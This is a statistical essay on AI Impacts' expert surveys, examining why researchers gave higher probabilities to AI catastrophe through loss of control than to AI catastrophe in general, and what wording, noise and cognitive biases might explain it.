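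### Why the gap was smaller in 2022

All three explanations rely on the phrase about disempowerment, the assumption of HLMI and the five boxes, which were the same in 2022. If these features caused the gap, it should have been about as large that year, but the means differed by only 1.7 points (14% and 15.7%).

The small number of answers explains some of this. With 149 respondents, the 2022 mean for the general extinction question has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The real gap among the researchers in the pool could easily have been four or five points, though seven is unlikely.

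Between the waves, the five-way mean fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for the general extinction question rose slightly. Given the sampling error in both waves, the true mean for the general question could still have fallen by about three points, but a fall of five points is unlikely. The answers to the two questions therefore seem to have changed differently, which is strange if most respondents were thinking of the same events both times.

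The mean for "extremely bad" was 9% in both 2016 and 2023, so the 2022 figure may be the unusual one. If many unworried people left the 2022 survey early, as the previous section suggested they might have, their absence would have raised that year's mean for "extremely bad" and probably the mean for the general extinction question too. The apparent stability of the general question's mean would then hide a real increase in concern between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts also changed some of the survey's order and flow in 2023, according to its page on that wave, and this could have affected the answers to either question.

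Another possibility is that researchers changed how they sorted outcomes. The launch of ChatGPT and a year of public debate about AI risk came between the two waves. Some researchers may still have expected permanent disempowerment but stopped thinking of it as extremely bad. If they had moved it to the next category, "on balance bad", that category's mean should have risen by several points, but it rose only from 17% to 18%.

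Grace first drew AI Impacts' inference from the 2022 data, when the two means were close, as were the medians. By 2023 the means had diverged, but Grace and colleagues kept the argument, with a cautious "might", based on medians that had had little chance to differ.

### Comparing each person's two answers

Nearly everyone who finished the 2023 survey answered both kinds of question, and Grace and colleagues have made the anonymised data public, so it should be possible to compare about 1,300 pairs of answers and see which question each person gave the higher number. Their journal article reports each question's results separately and doesn't include this comparison, and neither do AI Impacts' results page and *FAQ*. Ben Weinstein-Raun's reanalysis of the 2023 survey, which the AI Impacts blog published with open-source code in December 2024, would be a convenient starting point.

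The pairs could help separate the explanations. If people counted milder disempowerment as "on balance bad", their answer to the general extinction question should usually be no higher than the total they gave to "on balance bad" and "extremely bad". A respondent who put 30% on "on balance bad", 2% on "extremely bad" and 25% on extinction or disempowerment fits this pattern, because 25% is below the total of 32%. If the same respondent had put only 3% on "on balance bad", the total would be 5%, and the answers would need another explanation.

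If fear of weaker AI caused the gap, the gap should be larger among people who expect HLMI to arrive late or never, because in their view weaker AI has more time to cause a catastrophe first. AI Impacts randomly assigned some respondents to forecast the full automation of labour instead of HLMI, but about 1,700 people gave usable dates for HLMI, so roughly 800 of them should also have answered the general extinction question.

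Partition dependence would instead produce a cluster of answers at exactly 50% from people who had given "extremely bad" a much lower probability. These answers would probably come mostly from respondents with little prior opinion to move them away from 50%. The survey recorded how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so an analyst could check this too.

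Respondents could adjust their later answer to match the earlier one, so comparing the two answers may understate how differently they would have answered if they had seen only one of the questions. To measure that effect, AI Impacts would have to show the two questions in random order or give each to a separate group.

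## "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems"

In 2022 AI Impacts also added a version of the extinction question with a more specific cause. It asks for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome, extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The general extinction question has the same wording, except that the cause is future AI advances.

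Grace and colleagues published the same statistics for both questions in both waves. The standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread around their mean.

| Wave and question | Answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Width of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, general | 149 | 15.7% | 22.1 | 5% | 19 points |
| 2022, control | 162 | 20.5% | 26.2 | 10% | 29 points |
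| 2023, general | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23 | 5% | 19 points |
| 2023, control | 661 | 19.4% | 26 | 10% | 29 points |

The control question drew higher answers than the general question, both at the median and near the top. Its median was 10%, and the middle half of its answers spanned 29 percentage points. The lower edge of that range must lie between 0 and 10%, so the upper edge lies between 29 and 39%. A quarter of the people who saw the control question therefore answered 29% or more. For the general question, the highest quarter of answers started somewhere between 19 and 24%.

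### Is the event really narrower?

The higher answers are puzzling only if loss of control is one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe. That is the natural reading, since an advanced AI system can't exist without AI advances.

A respondent could avoid this contradiction by reading "causing" as a question about blame. Someone might think that AI advances are harmless in themselves and that only people's failure to manage them could bring about a disaster, much as an investigator blames a crash on the driver and not on the invention of the car. That person could consistently answer 0% to the general question and 10% to the control question. This reading is strained, because by that standard hardly any technology causes anything, but people who produce AI advances for a living may be more open to it than most.

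If few respondents read the question that way, something else must explain the order of the medians. Grace called the 10% "weirdly more" than the 5% when the first results came out in August 2022. AI Impacts suggested two explanations, noise and the representativeness heuristic. The published statistics are enough to test the first.

### Testing for noise

Noise here means that, by luck, the control group included more worried people.

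The standard error of the difference between two means indicates how large a gap luck typically produces. It depends on the standard deviation (SD) and the number of answers (n) in each group:

standard error = √(SD₁² / n₁ + SD₂² / n₂)

For the two waves, this gives:

- 2022: √(22.1² / 149 + 26.2² / 162) = 2.74 points. The gap is 20.5 − 15.7 = 4.8 points, or 1.75 standard errors.
- 2023: √(23² / 1,321 + 26² / 661) = 1.19 points. The gap is 19.4 − 16.2 = 3.2 points, or 2.7 standard errors.

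If the wording made no difference to the average answer, luck would produce a gap of at least 1.75 standard errors, in one direction or the other, about 8% of the time. The 2022 result alone is therefore weak evidence of anything, and AI Impacts was right to suggest noise. A gap of 2.7 standard errors would occur less than 1% of the time. Combining the waves, with more weight on the larger one, gives a gap of about 3.5 points and 3.2 standard errors, which luck would produce roughly once in 600 attempts. (This treats the two waves as independent, although some researchers may have taken part in both.)

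The calculation also favors chance as an explanation, because it assumes that a coherent group would give the same average answer to both questions. A coherent group should give a lower average on the control question if it sees any danger in AI apart from loss of control. Suppose researchers on average assign three percentage points to misuse and other routes. The control mean should then have been three points below the general mean in 2023, but it was 3.2 points above. Chance would have to account for the full 6.2-point difference, which is more than five standard errors.

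The share of respondents who answered 10% or more gives a less clear result. The 2023 gap between 47% and 51.4% is about 1.8 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. This test is weaker than the test of the means because it treats answers of 10% and 60% as the same, and much of the difference between the groups is in the higher answers.

The medians are the weakest evidence that the wording mattered. In the two 2023 groups combined, 48.5% of respondents answered 10% or more. Suppose the wording made no difference and that share of the pool would answer 10% or more to either question. In random groups of the 2023 sizes, the median would then be below 10% for the general question and 10% or more for the control question about one time in five. The chance is about the same for the smaller 2022 groups, so the pattern would appear in both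 waves about one time in 25, which is unusual but quite possible.

So the means make luck an unlikely explanation for the whole gap, and the famous pair of medians adds little to that.

### How a few answers doubled the median

The size of the gap between the medians, 5% and 10%, may still be due to chance. About 340 of the 661 people who saw the control question in 2023 answered 10% or more. The median was the 331st answer, so it would have fallen below 10% if ten of those people had answered 5% instead. In the general group, about 621 of 1,321 people answered 10% or more, and that median would have risen to 10% if another 40 had done so.

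Grace suspected something like this in 2022, and pointed out that the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%, which exists because people tend to round their answers to multiples of five and ten.

Respondents to the ESPAI have little reason to be more precise. In the introduction to the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts asked for "current best guesses" and estimated that the whole survey would take around 15 minutes. Very few respondents probably spent that time deciding between 6% and 8%.

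If people round to the nearest five, an answer of 5% could mean anything from 2.5 to 7.5%, and 10% anything from 7.5 to 12.5%. Medians of 5% and 10% could then come from beliefs of 3% and 12%, or of 7.4% and 7.6%. Some people round to the nearest ten, so their "10%" could mean anything from 5 to 15%, which overlaps with the range for 5%. The two medians alone therefore don't establish that the typical beliefs behind them differ.

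Rounding turns a small difference into a large one, but it doesn't explain why the control answers were higher at all. If both groups round in the same way, rounding should have little effect on the gap between their means, because the errors roughly cancel in the subtraction. The control mean was 1.3 times the general mean in 2022 and 1.2 times in 2023. These ratios are a better guide to the effect of the wording than the doubled median, but they are still above one, and coherent beliefs would put them at one or below.

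### Why a specific story can seem more likely

AI Impacts' second explanation comes from research on the conjunction effect, in which people judge a specific, easily pictured event more probable than a broader event that includes it. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman reported many examples in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). One of their experiments closely resembles the ESPAI because its participants were professionals who each saw only one version of the question.

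The experiment took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of the 115 participants were analysts in industry, universities or research institutes, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations at some point in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland.

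Participants chose from nine values that ran from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. The geometric mean was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, a statistically significant difference of more than three times. A few very high answers affect a geometric mean less than an ordinary mean.

*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on this research, points out that using separate groups rules out an innocent explanation. People who see both statements side by side may take the shorter one to mean "suspension but no invasion", which could well be less likely than the longer one. In Istanbul, the people who judged the shorter statement never saw the longer one. The ESPAI also used separate groups, so nobody had that reason to think the general extinction question meant AI catastrophes other than loss of control.

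The size of the effect varied. Tversky and Kahneman also asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia about disasters in 1983. Half judged the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average was 2.2%. The other half judged the chance of a Californian earthquake that would cause such a flood, and their average was 3.1%. In another pair of questions, the average was 0.22% for a 30% fall in American oil consumption and 0.36% for the same fall together with a dramatic increase in oil prices.

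Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the oil effect was smaller than the Polish one because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices, so naming the cause adds little. The same may be true of AI. Loss of control is probably one of the first things a researcher thinks of when a survey mentions AI and human extinction, so naming it should raise the answers only modestly. An increase of 20 to 30% in the mean is consistent with a modest effect, though a ratio of ordinary means isn't strictly comparable with a ratio of geometric means.

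A study by Tversky and Kahneman helps to show when naming a cause affects how likely people think an outcome is. They described a secretive importer under police investigation to 171 students, who ranked four possible findings by probability. One finding was that the man had killed an employee, and half of the students were also given a motive, "to prevent him from talking to the police". The killing was ranked above the possibility that the man was a drug addict by 23% of the students who saw no motive and 50% of those who did. From this and similar problems, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that naming a motive or cause tends to raise an outcome's judged probability when the motive or cause explains the outcome well, seems fairly likely in itself and doesn't come to mind unprompted.

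Loss of control meets the first condition, and whether it meets the second depends on the respondent. The third should have become harder to meet between the two waves, because the public debate about AI in 2023 made loss of control a much more familiar idea. If the conjunction effect is responsible, the gap should therefore have shrunk. It fell from 4.8 to 3.2 points, but the standard error of that change is about three points, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

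Researchers who work with probability every day would probably be less prone to this mistake if they saw both questions, but their training may not help if they see only one. When Tversky and Kahneman asked the same students about a group and a smaller group within it, 65% of those without statistical training gave the smaller group the higher number, compared with 28% of advanced Stanford students who had taken statistics courses. In another of their problems, each person saw only one version, and trained and untrained people answered alike. Training helps people apply the rule for nested events when they notice that it applies, which is harder for someone who sees a single ESPAI question and has no other to compare it with.

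### Dread

People also pay more for protection against vivid dangers. The Decision Lab's *Risk as Feelings Theory* describes a 1993 study in which people were more willing to pay for air-travel insurance that covered terrorist attacks than for insurance that covered all possible causes. The second policy also covers terrorist attacks, so it is worth at least as much as the first.

The parallel with the control question is close, but respondents to that question gave probabilities, not prices. A traveller might know that terrorism is only one of many causes of death and still pay more because the thought of it is frightening. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) criticises theories of choice in which people weigh only how likely and how desirable the outcomes are, and argues that feelings have a role of their own.

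Feelings could affect the ESPAI answers too, since the two questions differ in tone. The word "advances" suggests progress, so respondents who read it may think of better medicine before they think of disaster, whereas "inability" suggests failure from the start. The insurance result makes this effect plausible but can't show that it happened here. AI Impacts could check by replacing "future AI advances" with a neutral phrase such as "future AI systems" for some respondents.

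### Support theory

Tversky and Derek Koehler later published a more general account of such results, *Support Theory* (1994). Its central idea is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves, so they can give different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event.

Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that a person can find or recall for it. If s stands for support, the judged probability that A is true rather than B is:

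P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Now suppose that A covers two possibilities, A₁ and A₂, without mentioning either. Support theory assumes that people overlook some of the evidence for possibilities that a description doesn't mention:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Listing the possibilities, which the theory calls unpacking, therefore tends to raise the judged probability.

To see how this could produce the ESPAI result, suppose a researcher finds support of 90 for "no catastrophe" and 10 for "future AI advances causing a catastrophe". Their answer to the general question is 10 / (10 + 90), or 10%. When a question lists the routes to catastrophe separately, the same researcher finds support of 12 for loss of control, 5 for misuse and 3 for everything else.

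| What the question mentions | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances in general | 10 / (10 + 90) | 10% |
| Loss of control only | 12 / (12 + 90) | 12% |
| Loss of control, misuse and everything else | 20 / (20 + 90) | 18% |

The researcher gives one route a higher probability than all routes together, as long as nobody lists the others. (The calculation for loss of control keeps the support for the alternative at 90, on the assumption that the researcher doesn't stop to add misuse to it.)

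Support theory permits this result but doesn't strictly predict it. The inequality requires only that the whole have no more support than its parts added together. If loss of control had a support of 8 instead of 12, the inequality would still hold (8 + 5 + 3 is more than 10), and the researcher would answer 8% to the control question, which is coherent with 10% for the general one. Explaining the survey with support theory therefore requires a further assumption, that the phrase about control brings to mind more evidence of danger than the phrase about advances does. This is plausible, since decades of argument and fiction concern machines that people can't control.

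Expertise may not prevent people from discounting possibilities that a question leaves unspecified. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine: Discounting Unspecified Possibilities*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues applied support theory to look for this habit in physicians, who estimate probabilities as part of their work. The general extinction question leaves every possibility unspecified.

A different mistake could also lower the general answers. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two alone, although it must be at least as likely as either. Their answers looked as if they had averaged the two likelihoods, and they weren't simply reading "or" as "one but not both".

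A researcher might give 10% to catastrophe through loss of control, 4% to misuse and 1% to all other routes, with no overlap between them. Their answer to the general question should then be 15%, but it would be 5% if they averaged the three numbers. The 10% and 5% match the two ESPAI medians, but it is easy to invent numbers that do. Carlson and Yates also named the alternatives in their questions. ESPAI respondents would have to think of the routes themselves and then average them, and those who answer in a few seconds probably do neither.

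None of these explanations implies that the lower answer is more accurate. Naming loss of control might lead people to overestimate its likelihood because it makes a good story, in which case the control answers are too high. Or it might remind them of a real danger they had forgotten, in which case the general answers are too low.

### Taking loss of control as given

Some respondents may have answered a different question. The probability that the control question asks for is a product of two others:

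P(catastrophe through loss of control) = P(loss of control) × P(catastrophe if people lose control)

A researcher who thinks there is a 25% chance that people will lose control of advanced AI, and a 40% chance of catastrophe if they do, should answer 10%. Someone with the same views who read the question in a hurry could take the loss of control as given and answer 40%.

The question's grammar makes this mistake easy to make. Both questions ask for the probability of one thing "causing" another. In the general question the cause is future AI advances, which almost everyone expects, so taking them for granted doesn't change the answer. But humans may never lose the ability to control AI, so taking the cause for granted in the control question changes the answer a great deal. The word "inability" adds to the difficulty because it sounds like a standing fact about people rather than an event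 that may not occur.

The gap could arise even if only a minority of respondents took loss of control as given. Suppose they average 40%, while everyone else in the 2023 control group averages 16.2%, the same as the general group. Then about 13% of the control group would have to read the question this way to bring the group's mean to 19.4%. If everyone else attributes only three quarters of the total danger to loss of control, their average is about 12%, and the required share rises to roughly a quarter.

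Tversky and Kahneman considered a similar explanation for one of their results. They told students about a health survey of men in British Columbia and asked what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second group is part of the first, but 65% of 147 students gave a higher percentage for the second. Perhaps those students had taken the age as given and estimated how common heart attacks are among men over 55.

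To find out, Tversky and Kahneman put that question to 55 other students, whose average answer was 59%. The students who had made the mistake had given an average of 45%. They concluded from this difference that people don't simply swap one question for the other. They proposed that the question about heart attacks among older men comes more naturally, and that its high answer acts as an anchor, a starting point that people don't move far enough from.

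This counts against the idea that everyone who gave too high an answer had misread the question, but an average of 45% could also come from some students answering the wrong question and others making a smaller error. The students' question was also much clearer than the ESPAI's, because it asked for men who were "both" over 55 and had had a heart attack. The control question has no "both" or "and", so a larger share of people may have taken its first part for granted.

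If the conjunction effect raised the answers, researchers hold inconsistent beliefs about AI risk, or at least come up with them when asked. If some respondents instead took loss of control as given, their beliefs may be consistent, and the 10% median mixes answers to two different questions. AI Impacts could then no longer use that median as evidence that the median researcher gives at least a 5% chance to catastrophe of any kind, because someone can think catastrophe is likely if people lose control and still think it very unlikely overall.

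### Data that would separate the explanations

The public data from 2023 allow a better test of whether the 3.2-point gap is due to chance, because nearly everyone in both groups also answered the five-way question. If the group asked about control happened to be more worried, it should also have given "extremely bad" a higher average probability. An analyst could adjust for any difference between the groups on that answer. If the gap remained, chance would be an even less plausible explanation.

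The distribution of answers could also help distinguish the two explanations. If some respondents took loss of control as given, some of them should consider catastrophe nearly certain, so the control question should have an unusual number of answers around 80 or 90%. The conjunction effect would more likely raise many answers slightly. The published standard deviations don't distinguish between them. In 2023 the standard deviation was 26 for the control question and 23 for the general question, but raising every answer to the general question by a fifth would increase its standard deviation to 27.6, so the wider spread doesn't require a separate group of people who misread the question.

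If naming loss of control affects answers by reminding people of a danger they had overlooked, it should have the largest effect on those who had hardly thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and little effect on those with a particular interest in them. The survey recorded how much respondents had thought about these impacts, but splitting the 661 people who were asked about loss of control into smaller groups would leave large margins of error.

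Testing new versions of the question would be more decisive. One group could read "Suppose that humans prove unable to control future advanced AI systems" and then estimate the chance of extinction or disempowerment. Answers far above the 19.4% average would show that most respondents to the original question had not assumed loss of control, though a minority might have. Answers close to that average would suggest that many had.

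Another group could be asked a version of the general question that lists the ways AI advances might cause a catastrophe, "through loss of control, deliberate misuse or any other route". Support theory predicts that their answers would be well above 16.2%, and perhaps above the answers to the question about human inability to control AI. If the gap between the original answers arose only because respondents misread the control question, adding the list should make little difference.

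AI Impacts could also ask for the probability of losing control before asking for the probability of a catastrophe through loss of control. When Tversky and Kahneman did the equivalent in the health survey, first asking what percentage of the men were over 55, the error rate fell from 65% to 31%. It fell to 25% when students instead counted men out of a sample of 100, and to 11% with both changes. Adding the earlier question would probably make the answers more coherent whichever explanation is right, so it would be less useful for finding out which one is.

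The easiest way to gather evidence would be to listen to people as they answer. AI Impacts already develops its questions by having test respondents talk through what each question means to them as they take the survey. Asking a dozen researchers to read the control question aloud and explain how they reached their number could show whether they multiplied two probabilities, skipped the first, or wrote down a figure that felt right.

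## "Within the next 100 years": the version added in 2023

In 2023 AI Impacts introduced the hundred-year question, which repeats the general extinction question word for word and adds "within the next 100 years". Unlike the control question, which narrows the general question by naming a cause, this one narrows it only by time.

| 2023 result | Hundred-year question | General extinction question | Control question |
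|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 655 | 1,321 | 661 |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 14.4% | 16.2% | 19.4% |
| Share at 10% or more | 41% | 47% | 51% |

Adding a deadline and naming a cause both make the event narrower, so neither should make it more probable. Answers were lower with the deadline, but they were higher with the named cause.

One likely reason for the contrast is that mentioning loss of control gives respondents a scenario to picture, which is how the conjunction effect works, while adding "within the next 100 years" only excludes later outcomes.

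### The size of the difference

The standard deviation was 22.2 points for the hundred-year question and 23 for the general one. The formula from the previous section then gives the typical size of a chance difference between the two means:

standard error = √(22.2² / 655 + 23² / 1,321) = 1.07 points

The observed difference of 1.8 points is about 1.7 standard errors. If the deadline had no effect on the average answer, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

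The difference is clearer in the share of respondents who answered 10% or more, which was nearly six percentage points lower with the deadline. That is about 2.5 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap this large between 1 and 2% of the time. If everyone is coherent, those six points represent people who would put the probability of the catastrophe at 10% or more overall but below 10% for the next 100 years.

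The medians couldn't have shown this. About 270 of the 655 respondents answered 10% or more, and the median would have stayed below 10% unless about 58 of the others had also done so.

The deadline seems to have made little difference to the most worried respondents. Grace and colleagues report that the middle half of the answers spanned 19.9 percentage points with the deadline and 19 for the general question. The highest quarter of answers therefore started between 20 and 25% with the deadline, and between 19 and 24% without it. People who think AI is very likely to end humanity may also think it will do so fairly soon.

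### Nearly all of the risk within a century?

Taken at face value, the means imply that respondents put 89% of the total risk (14.4 / 16.2) before the autumn of 2123 and 11% after that. Given sampling error, the true gap between the means could be between about zero and 3.9 points, so the later share could be anywhere from zero to about a quarter.

This would make sense if respondents expect dangerous AI early in the 100-year period, and the survey's forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 suggests that they do. If HLMI arrived in 2047, there would still be 76 years left in the period for a catastrophe to happen.

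The forecast for HLMI depends on the question format, but both formats leave most of the 100-year period after it. Grace and colleagues gave some respondents fixed probabilities and asked for the number of years, and gave others fixed numbers of years and asked for the probabilities. The first format put the 50% point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away, which leaves 83 or 66 years. Respondents also gave a median probability of 60% that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of HLMI. If HLMI arrives in 2047, those 30 years end in 2077, well within the 100-year period.

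A 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 doesn't by itself explain the 89% figure, though. Suppose that any catastrophe would come soon after HLMI, and that the danger is the same whenever HLMI arrives. The share of the risk that falls within the century then equals the chance that HLMI arrives in that time. The forecast puts 50 percentage points before 2047, so another 39 would have to fall between 2047 and 2123, leaving only 11 for later dates and for HLMI never arriving.

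Relaxing these assumptions could move the figure in either direction. More of the risk would fall within the century if weaker AI could cause a catastrophe before HLMI, if the world would be less prepared for HLMI that arrived early, or if the people who worry most, and so contribute most to the mean, also expect HLMI soonest. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia may be an example of this last pattern, since they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others and gave a higher median answer to the extinction questions.

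A slow loss of power after HLMI would push some of the risk past the deadline. Respondents also forecast HLMI on the assumption that no major disruption interrupts science, so the dates they really expect may be later. (Their forecast for the full automation of labour, 2116, would leave almost none of the century.)

The year 2047 depends partly on how analysts combine the forecasts. Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' curves. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* says that using the median instead would change the combined curve considerably, but expresses very low confidence that this would be an improvement.

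So the HLMI forecast is compatible with most of the risk falling within a century, but it doesn't show that respondents worked this out before they answered.

### Did the deadline register?

Respondents may instead have paid little attention to the time limit. Someone asked about AI ending humanity might answer with a number that reflects how worried they are. That number would be much the same whether the question covered the next 20 years, the next 100 or the next 1,000.

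People can also ignore the deadline for a good reason. The general question mentions only "future AI advances", which a researcher may already take to mean advances in the next few decades. A 100-year limit then excludes nothing the researcher had in mind. In that case, the general question doesn't measure the probability of a catastrophe ever happening, because its answers leave out the distant future.

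The deadline, which comes at the end of a long sentence, is also a little ambiguous. Most readers will take it to mean that the extinction or disempowerment has to happen by 2123. But suppose people gradually hand over decisions to AI systems from 2090 onwards, and the change becomes irreversible in 2140. Respondents might disagree about whether this counts, because the disempowerment began before the deadline but only became permanent after it. If many people read the deadline loosely, the hundred-year answers would be close to the general ones even among respondents who thought carefully about dates.

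Respondents can react to time limits. Elsewhere in the 2023 survey, the median probability of explosive technological progress was 20% for the first two years after HLMI and 80% for the first 30 years. That difference is much larger than the one between the extinction questions, but the comparison isn't quite fair. There were 298 answers for the first period and 297 for the second, which suggests that the same people estimated both, and anyone who sees "2 years" next to "30 years" will notice that the second number should be higher. The people who answered the hundred-year question had no second period to compare it with. The difference between two years and 30 also matters for the speed of progress, whereas a century and all of time may differ little for someone who expects the danger by 2070.

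The six-point difference in the share of respondents who answered 10% or more suggests that some took the deadline into account. It doesn't show how many others would have answered differently if they had considered it, because someone who expects no danger after 2123 should give the same number for both questions.

AI Impacts could test this better by asking one group about the next 25 years, a period that would end around the time when HLMI has a 50% chance of being feasible. Respondents who take the deadline seriously and expect most of the danger to come from HLMI should average well below 14.4%. An average close to 14.4% would suggest that most people either ignore the deadline or fear weaker AI much more than expected.

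The public data from 2023 could help show whether respondents took the hundred-year deadline into account. Roughly 400 people should have given both a usable forecast for HLMI and an answer to the hundred-year question. An analyst could compare the mean answers to the hundred-year and general questions among people who expect HLMI very late. If respondents considered the deadline, the gap should be large in this group, since someone who expects HLMI in 2200 should see far less danger before 2123 than after it. The gap should be small among people who expect HLMI soon. If a third of the respondents qualified as late, the margin of error for their gap would be about five points, which is too wide to detect a small effect but probably not a large one.

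### A floor under the general answer

The hundred-year question also supports Grace's argument that catastrophe of any kind is at least as likely as the outcomes in the narrower versions, so three medians of at least 5% imply at least 5% for the wider question. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace uses this argument to answer critics who thought only a small part of the sample had answered a question about extinction. The three versions received 2,637 answers in total.

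The reasoning works even if people disagree about what happens after the deadline. Suppose five researchers put the chance of catastrophe in the next century at 0, 2, 5, 10 and 40%. The median is 5%, and three of the five answered 5% or more. Whatever those three expect after 2123, their totals can't fall below 5%, so the median total can't either. The median total may be higher, though. If the researcher who answered 2% adds 18 percentage points for later centuries and the others add nothing, the totals are 0, 20, 5, 10 and 40%, and their median is 10%.

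But the argument treats each answer as the respondent's real belief about the narrow event. If the wording itself raises the answers, the floor can end up too high. In this example, naming loss of control adds three percentage points to everyone's answer:

| Researcher | Belief about catastrophe from any AI advance | Belief about catastrophe through loss of control | Answer to the control question |
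|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| B | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| C | 3% | 2% | 5% |
| D | 6% | 5% | 8% |
| E | 20% | 15% | 18% |
| Median | 3% | 2% | 5% |

All five researchers have coherent beliefs. An analyst who sees only their answers to the control question would conclude that the median probability they assign to catastrophe from any AI advance is at least 5%, when it is 3%.

The ESPAI can be used to check for this, because AI Impacts also asked about the wider event. If the narrower answers set a true floor, the general answers should be at least as high. Compared with the answers to the hundred-year question, the general answers are at least as high on the median, the mean and the share of respondents who gave 10% or more, but they are lower than the answers to the control question on all three measures.

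The failure doesn't show whether the control answers are too high or the general answers too low. If the general answers are too low, the floor should be 10%. Grace's "at least 5%" fits both possibilities, but the control answers can support it only if the wording didn't inflate them too much.

The combined median of 5% seems robust to some error. To test whether dropouts could have distorted the results, Grace checked the 45th percentile of the three versions combined, the answer that 45% of respondents fall below or match. It was also 5%. At least 55% of the 2,637 people therefore answered 5% or more, about 130 more than the half that a median of 5% requires. Even if 130 people in the control group, a fifth of the group, had answered 5% or more only because of the wording, the combined median would still be 5%.

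The simplest solution is to leave out the control question. The other two versions have 1,976 answers in total, and each has a median of 5%. Because respondents rounded their answers, "around 5% or more" is safer than treating 5% as an exact minimum.

The hundred-year answers pass this check, but the wording could still inflate them. The gap between the means equals the risk that people see after 2123 minus any inflation. A gap of 1.8 points could reflect 1.8 points of later risk and no inflation, or 5 points of later risk and 3.2 points of inflation. We have less reason to suspect inflation here than with the control question, because a deadline doesn't suggest a new way for disaster to happen, although "the next 100 years" might make the danger feel closer.

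If respondents ignored the deadline, their answers would also overstate the risk they see in the next hundred years, but this would barely weaken Grace's conclusion. They would in effect have answered the general question, and their median of 5% would repeat the general result with new people. The claim that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2123 is less secure, because it holds only if respondents took the deadline into account.

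## Questions about loss of control that ask for no probability

In 2023 AI Impacts also asked about AI escaping human control without asking for a percentage. It gave 1,345 participants a list of eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserves over the next thirty years. Participants could choose "no", "a little", "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

Two of the scenarios resemble the control question. In one, "A powerful AI system has its goals not set right, causing a catastrophe". In the other, very powerful AI systems that have the wrong goals "reduce the role of humans in making decisions". Both outcomes can be much milder than the control question's, since a catastrophe may leave most people alive and a smaller role in decisions may be much less severe than permanent disempowerment. Both scenarios also have a deadline of 2053, while the control question has none.

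Respondents worried most about false information, such as deepfakes, which 86% thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues report that more than 30% thought the same of each of the eleven scenarios, and more than 50% thought so of six. Five of those six are false information, manipulation of public opinion, dangerous groups, authoritarian rulers and inequality, so at most one of the two scenarios about badly chosen goals reached a majority. Of these two, the catastrophe ranked seventh by extreme concern alone, and the shrinking human role ranked tenth.

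This seems odd next to the control question, which drew higher probabilities than either of the other extinction questions.

### Why concern is not a probability

Grace and colleagues point out that their results can't show whether a scenario concerns people because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both.

Suppose a researcher rates concern about a scenario by multiplying its probability by the harm it would do. The researcher is certain that AI will spread falsehoods and expects this to do 10 units of harm. The researcher gives a catastrophe from badly set AI goals a 1% chance, but expects it to do 1,000 units of harm if it happens. Both products are 10, so both scenarios get the same rating. A colleague who gives the catastrophe a 20% chance and expects 50 units of harm also arrives at 10. A reader who sees only the ratings can't tell whether a respondent gave the catastrophe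 a 1% chance or a 20% chance.

The 86% for false information is a share of respondents, so it isn't a probability either. It would stay the same if they all became twice as sure that deepfakes will spread.

Most respondents probably didn't decide how concerned to be by multiplying a scenario's probability by the number of deaths it would cause. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, which should count as an extreme concern by almost any standard. At least half of the respondents to each extinction question answered 5% or more, yet for at least one of the two scenarios about badly chosen goals, no more than half reported even substantial concern.

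The thirty-year limit may explain part of this. In the combined forecast, HLMI reaches a 50% chance only six years before the period ends. Someone who expects the danger to begin around 2060 can consistently give it a 10% chance overall and report little concern about the next thirty years. Deepfakes, by contrast, already existed in 2023, so respondents didn't have to imagine them.

An analyst could use the public data to compare the ratings with the probabilities people gave. If AI Impacts assigned the questions independently, about 320 people both rated the scenarios and answered the control question. If many of those who ticked "a little concern" for the catastrophe also gave it a probability of 10% or more, that would show that respondents can consider a disaster fairly likely and still not rate it as a major concern.

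### AI that seeks power

The 2023 survey also added a question about how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Between 649 and 667 people rated each trait, choosing from verbal categories such as "even chance" (40 to 60%).

"Take actions to attain power" was the only trait whose median answer was below an even chance. By comparison, 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69% expected that some would often surprise people.

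Grace and colleagues call power-seeking arguably the most sinister of the traits, because a prominent argument for extinction-level danger from AI depends on it. An answer of "below even chance" could still mean 30%, so the result does not show that most researchers reject that argument. A researcher who gives power-seeking systems a 30% chance of existing, and a one in three chance of causing a permanent catastrophe if they do, arrives at 10%, the median answer to the control question.

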